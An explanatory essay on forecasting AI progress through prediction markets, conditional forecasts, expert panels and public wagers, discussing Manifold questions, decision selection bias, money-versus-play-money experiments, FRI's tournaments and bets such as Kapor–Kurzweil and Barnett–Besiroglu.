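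If no model reaches 75 by the closing date, the creator extends the date instead of cancelling the bets. The price still works much like that of a conditional bet, but traders have to wait for a model to reach 75 and can't count on a refund.

The main dispute was over what "fewer people" meant. The creator first said it meant 60% of the people, or six for a team of ten, because ordinary developer tools might shrink a team a little and the question was about something close to a remote worker who can take on any task. A trader called AdamK objected that 20 people had already bet 6,000 mana (Manifold's play money, written Ṁ) on the original wording. Citing an answer from the AI model Claude, AdamK argued that this wording implied a cut of only 10–15%. The creator then settled on 80%. Under the clarification of 17 March 2025, the model must let ZeroPath do the same engineering work with 20%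 fewer people than it could have in March 2024. Eight people would have to do the work of ten, each producing 25% more. AdamK added that if the company avoided a hire because its team had become more productive, that should probably count too.

Another trader, pietrokc, later complained that the bar had moved the other way. pietrokc said the question was originally whether a firm could employ an AI as an engineer, and had become whether AI saves as much work as one engineer does. pietrokc joked that a car would meet that standard, since it saves a team of eight more than eight hours a day compared with walking or taking the bus to work. This history seems to be wrong, because AdamK quoted the words about fewer people in a comment that appears to predate the one that put a number on them. The two standards do differ, though. The 20% rule counts work that ZeroPath would otherwise employ somebody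 to do, which is a reasonable meaning of replacement. pietrokc wanted to count only an AI that could hold the job, carrying a project for a week without supervision.

The March 2024 baseline creates another problem. Engineers at ZeroPath may have already gained a good deal since then from AI models that scored below 75. If those models had made the team 25% more productive, the answer could be Yes almost regardless of what the new model added, and would have little to do with the exam score.

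The price of Yes on Manifold was 35% on 13 September 2025, 50% at the start of February 2026 and 81% on 9 May, when the question was still open. Between September and May the number of traders rose only from 69 to 77, and total trading from about Ṁ17,000 to about Ṁ18,000. A price can reasonably jump on little trading if everyone sees the same news, and there was some here. AdamK had asked whether the team was now 25% more productive, and someone who appears to be the creator replied that the question would "very likely" resolve Yes, "sometime this year". After that, traders were largely predicting a decision that the person making it had already described.

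The exam score was further off, with a best result of 48.4% in mid-February 2026, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The creator may also have to decide which version of the exam counts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, now lists the original as a legacy evaluation and includes a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

How the first model reaches 75 also matters. Some traders expected the answers to leak, so that a model could memorize them, although the exam's makers hold back a private set to check for this. Others thought the first model might be an internal system too expensive for ZeroPath to use. Even without leaked answers, a score of 75 might mean little for programming. Scale AI built the test with the Center for AI Safety, and cautions in *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* that a high score "would not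 alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". A low price on this question could therefore reflect doubts about the exam rather than about AI.

### Benchmark Gap #9

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* concerns a far more drastic outcome, in which firms stop hiring humans as software engineers, in the 2025 sense of the job. Traders bet on how many years this will take after a single model beats a list of the hardest current tests of software engineering. On 1 February 2026, the average forecast was 8.1 years. Market prices implied an 8% chance that it would happen in the first year, 5% or 6% for each of the next nine, and 45% that it would take more than ten.

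The question's conditions are easier to meet than its title suggests. It resolves even if every engineer stays employed but becomes a manager of AI systems, because humans will have stopped doing the core work of writing and testing code. An answer of three years would therefore not necessarily mean that any engineer had lost a job. The question also resolves if a few small firms or government departments keep hiring engineers as before.

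Hardly anyone has traded on this question. Manifold showed four traders and Ṁ60 of trading in July 2025, and five traders and Ṁ70 by December. Neither those totals nor the prices had changed by February. Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000, about 14 times the total traded on this question. Most of the first ten years also had nearly equal chances, which suggests that nobody had put much effort into working out whether the third year was more likely than the eighth.

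The average is also sensitive to how many years the site counts for "Above 10", which the other figures imply is about 12. If people who chose that answer expected 20 years, the average would be about 11.5 years.

On a companion question with a much milder outcome, traders gave a 73% chance that "entry level" AI programmers would be in industry use within two years of a model becoming superhuman at competitive programming. *Benchmark Gap #9* implies only about a 13% chance that human hiring will end within two years of its own condition being met. The questions differ in their conditions, but more in their outcomes, since a firm can use AI programmers and still hire people.

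### Why a conditional price is not an effect

Traders can treat a high test score as a sign of what a model can do without believing that the score causes firms to replace engineers. But a conditional price can mislead someone who uses it to choose an action, because the condition may come true mostly in worlds that already differed in other ways.

Suppose Congress is considering a law to license the most powerful AI models, and traders price the chance of a major AI accident with and without the law. AI has a 25% chance of proving dangerous over the next few years and a 75% chance of staying fairly tame. If AI is dangerous, alarming near misses prompt Congress to pass the law 60% of the time, compared with 10% if AI is tame. In either case, the law cuts the risk of an accident by a quarter.

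| Chance of a major accident | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| If AI is dangerous | 30% | 40% |
| If AI is tame | 3% | 4% |
| Price of the conditional contract | 21% | 9% |
| If Congress decided by a coin toss | 10% | 13% |

The law makes everyone safer, but when it passes, the odds are two to one that AI is dangerous. Well-informed traders would therefore price an accident at 21% with the law and 9% without it, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that the law more than doubles the risk.

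The bias can also make a decision look better than it is. If a company releases a model only when its internal safety tests go well, traders will set a low price on harm conditional on release, because they can infer the test results. A manager who skipped the tests because of that low price would be making a serious mistake. Hanson, who calls this problem decision selection bias, warned in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision makers know things that traders don't.

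*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), cites a play-money market that gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets put the chance of a declaration at 5% and of a launch at 6%. Together, these prices imply a 0.9% chance of a declaration followed by a launch (0.05 × 0.18). That leaves 5.1% for a launch without a declaration, which means a 5.4% chance of a launch if NATO didn't declare a no-fly zone (0.051 / 0.95). The difference between 18% and 5.4% could mean that a no-fly zone would be dangerous, which Dynomight thought was probably right. But the prices could look the same if a declaration instead revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks too.

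### Letting the market decide

Hanson has long argued that organizations should use conditional markets to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy. A company's board could compare the share price that traders expect if it fires the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that the prices would reflect what a dismissal reveals as well as what it causes. It helps a little if the bets concern a dismissal next week and the share price in six months, because a later fall in the price can't have caused the dismissal. But the dismissal could still be a sign that the board's chair hates the chief executive enough to wreck the company.

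Dynomight argues that promising in advance to do whatever the market favors doesn't avoid this problem, and uses bent coins to show why. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 60% of the time. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents. But if a laboratory first scans the coin and refunds the bet unless heads is more likely than tails, the bet is worth 60 cents, because it goes ahead only with the 60% coin. If the coin is flipped only when the market price is above 50 cents, the market works like a less reliable scanner, so traders will bid more than they think the coin is worth.

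This can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads, and the organizers flip only the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader may pay more for B in the hope that other people will discover which kind it is. If B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, it will be flipped, and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, they will sell, and the trader will get his money back. An untested AI policy that might be excellent or useless could trade at a higher price than a dependable one for the same reason.

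Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied that this reasoning holds only for bids that don't affect the decision. Somebody has to push B's price past A's, and that person can't assume that others have inspected the coin. If a trader accidentally bids a doubtful coin up from 40 to 51 cents just before the market closes, he should sell, because it would be absurd to treat the price he just set as evidence that the coin is good. Soares accepted that the prices of options likely to lose are unreliable, but he thought this didn't yet show that the market would choose the wrong one. Dynomight answered that only a trader who knows he is the last to bid has a clear reason to be honest, which helps little in a market meant to combine many people's beliefs.

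Hanson replied that prices move toward whichever conditional estimate makes traders the most money, and that decision makers should use the same estimate. When Dynomight pressed him on whether that estimate is causal, he declined to say which kind of estimate a decision requires.

Soares's argument about the two coins is the stronger one, because a trader who bids B above A takes on the risk that B always lands tails. But his reply applies only when the market controls the decision, so it doesn't cover the licensing law, where Congress makes the decision.

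The cleanest remedy is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight suggested rolling a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker does as she likes, perhaps after looking at the prices. On a 20, she tosses a coin to choose and the bets count. Traders then have to predict what each choice would lead to when a coin toss made it, so the choice reveals nothing about the world. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, goes further and would cancel the bets 99.9% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for.)

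Critics pointed out that traders won't study a question if they expect a refund 999 times in a thousand. The reply is to raise the rewards a thousandfold. A sponsor who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders could instead offer $10 million, payable only if the bets count. For little more than $10,000, the sponsor could insure against having to pay. One skeptic thought traders would want more than a thousandfold increase to accept such a small chance that their bets would count.

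Another commenter noted that nobody can make someone else's decisions random. Someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple decide by rolling a die, and Congress is unlikely to pass AI laws by lottery. Hanson has suggested bets that count only if an election is almost tied, since the winner is then largely a matter of chance. The equivalent for an AI law would be a bill that passes or fails by a vote or two, though a narrow result can have consequences of its own. An AI company could more easily randomize smaller decisions, such as which customers get a new model first.

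### Choosing the conditions

Forecasters on Metaculus, which has no trading, can also make conditional predictions. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which they forecast a "child" question twice, once assuming that a "parent" question resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose assumption comes true. In an early example, the community gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if Bing didn't. These pairs can reveal that two people disagree about how events are linked, even when they agree on the chance of each event.

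The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used conditional forecasts to find out which events would change people's minds about AI. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would shift it substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much their probability of extinction would change if it happened or didn't.

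From these forecasts, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much the answer to each question should reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction on average. A question scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen, even if it would transform the person's opinion. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

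The comparison favors the interview questions because the researchers wrote them to be informative about extinction, while the popular questions weren't written for that purpose. The forecasters were also predicting how they would change their minds, which people may do badly. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links to be causal. When traders priced the same conditions in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, they gave an AI catastrophe a higher chance if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 than if it doesn't. Revenue would not directly cause a catastrophe, but it is a sign of how capable and widespread AI has become.

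A bet on one condition may also be informative to one side of the argument and nearly irrelevant to the other. In FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, while the questions that mattered most to worried participants tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

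Forecasts about AI policy have had even fewer contributors. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop on government policies and cooperation between AI companies. About 20 people took part, but each question received only five or six forecasts on average, and the organizers warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* opened four of FRI's indicators to the public, each paired with the extinction question. Some of the indicators will resolve decades before the series ends in July 2100, but forecasters who predict that humanity will survive must wait until then for their scores.

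## Experiments and tournaments on whether stakes improve forecasts

Advocates of betting expect people to forecast more carefully when they have money to lose. Researchers have tested the idea on football games, world politics and psychology experiments. A direct comparison of real money with play money found no difference in accuracy, while other experiments found that accuracy depends a good deal on who makes the forecasts and how they are combined. Nearly all the forecasting questions in this research had clear answers within months, unlike many questions about AI.

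### Real money against play money

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared real-money and play-money markets on the same 208 American football games, played over 14 weeks in the autumn of 2003. The study recorded the last price before noon on the day of each game on TradeSports, an Ireland-based site that used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The traders didn't know about the comparison.

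TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, were almost equally accurate. Favorites traded at an average of 65.1 on TradeSports and won 65.9% of the time, while favorites on NewsFutures traded at an average of 65.6 and won 66.8% of the time. The average gap between the price and the outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. Both sites had a Brier score of about 0.22, against 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th.

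Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money canceled out. It gives traders a reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich because of luck or inheritance. On NewsFutures, traders could become rich only by predicting well, and some had multiplied their starting allowance by as much as 20,000.

NewsFutures wasn't entirely free of money, because its richest players could bid their winnings on a few real prizes each month. Its chief executive was also the paper's lead author, so he had a commercial interest in the result. A bigger limitation is that football fans already have more information than they can use, so any sensible method may give nearly the same forecast, leaving money little room to improve it. Prices on the two sites differed by only 3.4 points on average, so neither could have beaten the other by much. *Prediction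 Without Markets* (Goel et al., 2010) found that the Las Vegas betting market was only 1% more accurate than a poll of football enthusiasts, and 3% more accurate than a statistical model with three parameters.

The result probably carries over to AI questions on which the evidence is public and widely discussed, such as whether a company will release a model this month. It is less likely to carry over to questions that require research. To forecast a score on an obscure programming test, a trader might have to spend days reading the test's problems and trying models on them, and real money should encourage that kind of effort.

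### Markets against polls

In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used it to run experiments. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) compared markets with "prediction polls", in which people enter probabilities and receive accuracy scores. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a market, a poll they answered alone, or a poll they answered in a team of up to 15. Market participants traded play money, so the experiment compared two ways of rewarding and combining forecasts without anyone risking their own money.

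Which method won depended on the arithmetic. The market beat a simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50%. The last step may look like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose several people each have a different piece of evidence for an event, and each says 70%. Someone who had seen all the evidence would be more confident than that. The usual formula turns an average p into

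pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is a number above 1 that researchers choose from earlier seasons. If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov writes that the polls reduced errors by 10–20% compared with the market.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed another difference between the methods by using the same people for both. The 535 volunteers traded in one of the project's play-money markets and had to type in the probability they gave the event before confirming an order. They earned nothing extra for accurate probabilities. The table gives the results for 113 questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. The scores use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.5.

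| Forecast | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the line above | 0.210 |

The difference between 0.227 for the price and 0.210 for the adjusted beliefs could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two scored no better than the beliefs alone, but it improved on the price much more consistently. The average was closer to the truth than the price on 85% of the questions, which is very unlikely to be luck.

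This result is some evidence against the view that people reveal what they think only when they have something at stake. If that were true, the unrewarded answers that traders typed in before trading should add no information beyond the trades themselves. But the traders could see the market price when they answered, so their answers already included some of the market's information. The experiment is good evidence for asking traders what they think as well as letting them trade, and weaker evidence for replacing the market with a survey.

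Later in the tournament, the project tested how much it helped to choose better forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares ordinary participants with an elite group, most of whom had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. On the same 0-to-2 scale, over 136 questions:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

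Using elite forecasters improved accuracy by about 21%, although their groups had less than a third as many people. The gap between markets and polls was smaller and could have been due to chance. A plain average of the elite forecasters' answers beat the most sophisticated average of everyone else's by 15%. The researchers didn't randomly assign elite forecasters to markets and polls, so the comparison between the two methods is less trustworthy for them than for ordinary forecasters.

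This method is hard to apply to AI because it depends on track records. Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that about 20 questions were enough to start identifying skilled forecasters. The median question in the tournament lasted 82 days, so people could build that record within a season. Someone who forecasts AI a decade ahead has to wait ten years for those forecasts to be scored.

AI questions also tend to have related answers, so a good record on them is weaker evidence of skill. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions give about as much information about average accuracy as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions are equivalent to about three independent ones. Organizers can instead choose forecasters who did well on questions about world politics, but then they have to assume that the same skill applies to AI.

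Atanasov and colleagues found that polls had their largest advantage over markets at the beginning of long questions, which favors polls for AI because questions about advanced AI have barely begun. But long questions in the tournament usually lasted only months. Participants also didn't have to tie up real money, so we can't tell from the experiment how a market of well-funded professionals would do. Atanasov acknowledged that strong financial incentives and thousands of traders might improve the markets.

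### Markets on whether studies replicate

Markets on scientific results are more like markets on AI than football markets are, since traders need specialist knowledge and most of the public has no opinion. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on whether published psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The traders, mostly academics, first gave probabilities in a survey. They then received tokens to trade and later exchange for money, so they could win money but couldn't lose their own.

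*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these markets with three later sets, covering 103 findings in total. If a price of 50% or more counts as a prediction that the finding will replicate, the markets were right 73% of the time. The average answer in a survey of the same people was right 66% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The markets' average error was clearly lower, at 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the survey, because their prices were more extreme. In Dreber's original set, the markets had been right on 70% of findings and the survey on 58%, so the markets' lead shrank when the later sets were added.

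Both methods were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, while about a third of the rest failed. Traders in the same profession may share the same mistaken beliefs, and a financial reward doesn't correct an error that nearly all of them make.

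A simple rule would have predicted which findings would replicate about as well as the markets did. The rule is to predict success for findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less and failure for the rest. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. The rule would have been right about 73% of the time, since about 74% of the findings in the first group replicated, compared with 28% in the second. It would be sensible to test AI markets the same way, by comparing their prices with a trend line through past scores, before crediting the traders with insight.

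These markets also worked with few trades, averaging about 76 each. 90% of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69 trades, and nearly two-thirds came in the first hour. This is encouraging for AI markets with only a few dozen traders, but the academics traded under unusually good conditions. They could read the original paper and the plan for the new experiment, and every question had the same form and a definite end. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, have since added trained trading programs to markets on 30 more replications. In most fields, these markets of people and programs did at least as well as markets of programs alone.

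### Scoring a forecast when no answer will come

All of these experiments compared forecasts with outcomes, but some questions about AI may never have a usable outcome. A forecast for 2100 can't help us choose policies now, and nobody would be around to score a forecast of extinction. Even a question about a test score can become useless. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

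*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another:

1. The organizers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart.
2. Each person gives their own probability and also predicts the median answer of the other group.
3. The organizers score the prediction by its distance from that median, so they can pay people immediately.

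If the other group's median for some risk is 5%, someone who predicted 6% gets a better score than someone who predicted 20%, whatever eventually happens. If both groups are skilled and trying to find the truth, the best way to predict the other group's answer is to work out the right answer.

When Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions with known outcomes, forecasters were about as accurate under it as under ordinary scoring. That is good evidence that people still make an effort when they are scored only against their peers' answers. But the method doesn't correct a mistake that both groups share. On AI, the people most worth hearing from may be researchers who have seen unpublished results. If such a researcher thinks a risk is 40% but knows that the others will say 5%, predicting 5% gets the best score.

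A self-resolving market uses a similar idea, with later traders taking the place of the second group. In the version from *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), people see all earlier forecasts and take turns to revise the current one. After each turn, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast, r, then replaces the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from p₀ to p receives

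r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

If a participant moved the market's probability from 40% to 60%, she gains 0.16 units if the market finishes at 70% and loses the same amount if it finishes at 30%. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, because too few others come after them to check their estimates fairly.

Under the formula, her expected payment is highest when p equals the final forecast she expects on average. If she believes 60%, that average should also be 60%, because later traders will know everything she has revealed and more. If she expected their better information to lead them to 70%, she should already believe 70% herself.

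Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by lying while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes perfectly rational traders and is not a test with people. Honesty also isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone expects the market to finish at 50% no matter what, anyone who moves it away from 50% expects to lose. On a heated question such as whether AI will cause human extinction, traders might find it easier to guess the fashionable answer than the true one.

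### How panels have done on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022, was the largest trial of reciprocal scoring on AI risk. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts, debated them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument barely changed either figure.

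In both groups, people who were better at predicting the others' answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This may be because better forecasters are less worried, or because most participants gave low estimates and people with typical views found it easier to guess what the others would say. Reciprocal scores can't separate these explanations.

The tournament also included short-term questions, some of which had resolved by 2025. FRI scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7%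 to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

That is a poor result for people chosen for their success at forecasting world politics, and it suggests that the skill may not carry over to AI. The four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all four benchmarks rose for much the same reasons. Across all the short-term questions, which also covered other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. FRI found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and views on extinction risk, so the results don't help much in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

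Forecasts from panels that nobody scores can be very unstable. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, a year before. The date for the full automation of labor had moved by 48 years. Changes of this size suggest that many respondents had never held a firm estimate, even though AI did advance quickly that year. FRI now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts, so it can check early answers while later questions are still open. It said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on that panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

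The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made the opposite mistake by expecting progress to be too fast. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI could surpass humans within a few years. In the story, AI agents score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score that August was 74.5%. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated very roughly that measurable progress had run at 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, something due after 24 months would take about 37. The group judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace.

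The group deserves credit for checking its work in public, but it graded itself, and the predictions without numbers left it plenty of room for judgment. The story also follows a single path without giving a probability for each step, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

One critic objected that the story's correct predictions were trivial and its bold ones were wrong. By the end of 2024, the critic argued, even programmers at a slow-moving insurance company could see that AI agents would soon help write code. The critic also said the story had missed how uneven real systems were, since they could perform at an elite level in mathematics while failing at visual tasks that a toddler can do. Another reader replied that the first useful agents didn't appear until spring 2025, and that the critic was remembering the past as more predictable than it had been. The reply is partly persuasive,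 because almost any correct forecast seems easy afterwards. Neither could point to odds that doubters had accepted when the story came out, which would have been the best evidence of how easy the predictions were.

### What panels and wagers each do better

When an informed opponent accepts a bet at even odds, the bet itself provides evidence that the prediction wasn't obvious to everyone. The opponent also has a strong reason to look for loopholes in the resolution criteria, whereas panel members in a hurry can ignore them. Markets are also open to people whom no organizer would think to invite. In 2022, a student who was sure that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 could not have changed the superforecasters' median date of 2035, but in an open market she could have bought contracts until the price moved.

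Panels are better than bets at finding out what a whole group thinks. Everyone answers the same questions, including people who would never bet, and they can give a probability for each possible date instead of only accepting or refusing one set of odds. Researchers can then compare experts directly with superforecasters, or learn that two people who disagree about extinction expect much the same from next year's models. Panel members can also forecast extinction, even though nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen, and they don't have to lock up money for ten years.

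The experiments give little reason to think that panels are much less accurate without stakes, at least on short-term questions with plenty of public evidence. The panels' worst errors on AI came from underestimating the pace of progress. Money might not have prevented this, since the academics who traded for cash on whether studies would replicate also shared the same errors. A panel can make such errors easier to catch by publishing a simple trend forecast beside each of its own, so that readers can later compare the two.

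## Public wagers on what AI can do

People who bet against each other in public have to write their own questions, unlike members of a panel, who answer questions somebody else wrote. The best-known wagers on AI's abilities concern a test or a list of tasks, and the bettors often learned only later how hard the tasks were. Three of these disputes have passed their deadlines, and in each the side that expected faster progress came out ahead, although the losers didn't always conclude that they had been wrong about anything important.

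### Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

Kapor and Kurzweil made the oldest of these wagers in 2002, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to the Long Now Foundation, the $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. The even odds imply a 50% probability that a computer will pass by then.

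Since then, people have announced more than once that a machine has passed the test. In 2014 the machine was a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. Kurzweil found it lacking and posted a transcript, and *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, made a much stronger claim in 2025. Their judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

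This would not settle the wager. *A wager on the Turing test* has three judges each interview the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, 24 times as long as a chat in the 2025 study. For the computer to pass, at least two judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

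A computer could fail the ranking test even if the judges couldn't tell it from the people. To pass, it must finish in the top two of four, with ties counting in its favor. If the judges ranked all four at random, its chance of passing would be 9 in 16. It would fail 44% of the time, and so would a fourth person who took its place. A session includes at least three such trials, and the rules don't make clear how many the computer has to pass. A committee of three will decide details like this. Kapor and Kurzweil each fill one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.

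Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before 2029 but must find the money for it, so a machine could be capable of passing some time before anyone proves it. In September 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that a machine would pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test in April 2029. That implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of 2029, yet a larger group on the same site gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Either the forecasters think his test is easier, or the two groups disagree.

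If Kurzweil wins, a machine will have passed for human under long questioning by people trying to detect it. But he could lose even if a machine is very capable, because it might seem too knowledgeable to be human, so a win for Kapor would be weak evidence about what AI can do.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven events

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, in which they listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the range of human abilities.) They offered even odds for a deadline at the start of 2026 and wanted 3-to-1 odds in their favor for 2030.

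Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on the 2026 version, which implies a 50% chance that at least two of the events would happen. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 version, which implies a 75% chance.

Barnett later went through the list and explained where he had gone wrong.

| Event | What Barnett thought he had missed |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone earns 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
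| A training run that uses 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Computing power for training had been doubling every six months, which would be fast enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
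| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | A former contestant may have exaggerated how hard this is |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Nothing, since he still thought he was right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, so he had set the bar lower than he meant to |

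A few months after the offer, a new model did far better on MATH than any before it. Barnett, who had judged the test by the difficult examples that people chose to post, downloaded the whole set and found many problems that ordinary software could solve. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23.

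Barnett paid before it was clear that any of the seven events had happened. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had reached 80% in all 57 subjects. He would probably have lost anyway. In February 2025, Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put the pair's chance of winning the 2026 bet on its written terms at 8%. A reader reviewing the list after about three years counted all the test and mathematics items as met, but not the robot or the car.

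Shortly after making the 2030 bet, Barnett said he expected to lose it. He had accepted because he thought his chance of winning was better than 25%, the break-even point at those odds. His loss therefore also doesn't mean that he had been confident.

Critics objected from the start that the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can, without contradiction, turn down a bet that requires a 75% chance of two milestones. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them very likely. The retracted post's author disagreed about the robot and car milestones, arguing that an AI could become dangerous by being extremely good at software while still seeing and moving badly. If so, those two milestones could stay unmet even if the post's warning came true. Another reader pointed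 out that anyone who took the bet and set aside the money would wait eight years for a 33% return, and could expect more from an index fund.

### Caplan and Barnett on university exams

By January 2023, Barnett was betting on faster progress. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reported that he had given ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm and that it had earned a D. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what people promise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Barnett bet him that by January 30, 2029, an AI would get an A or A− on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms.

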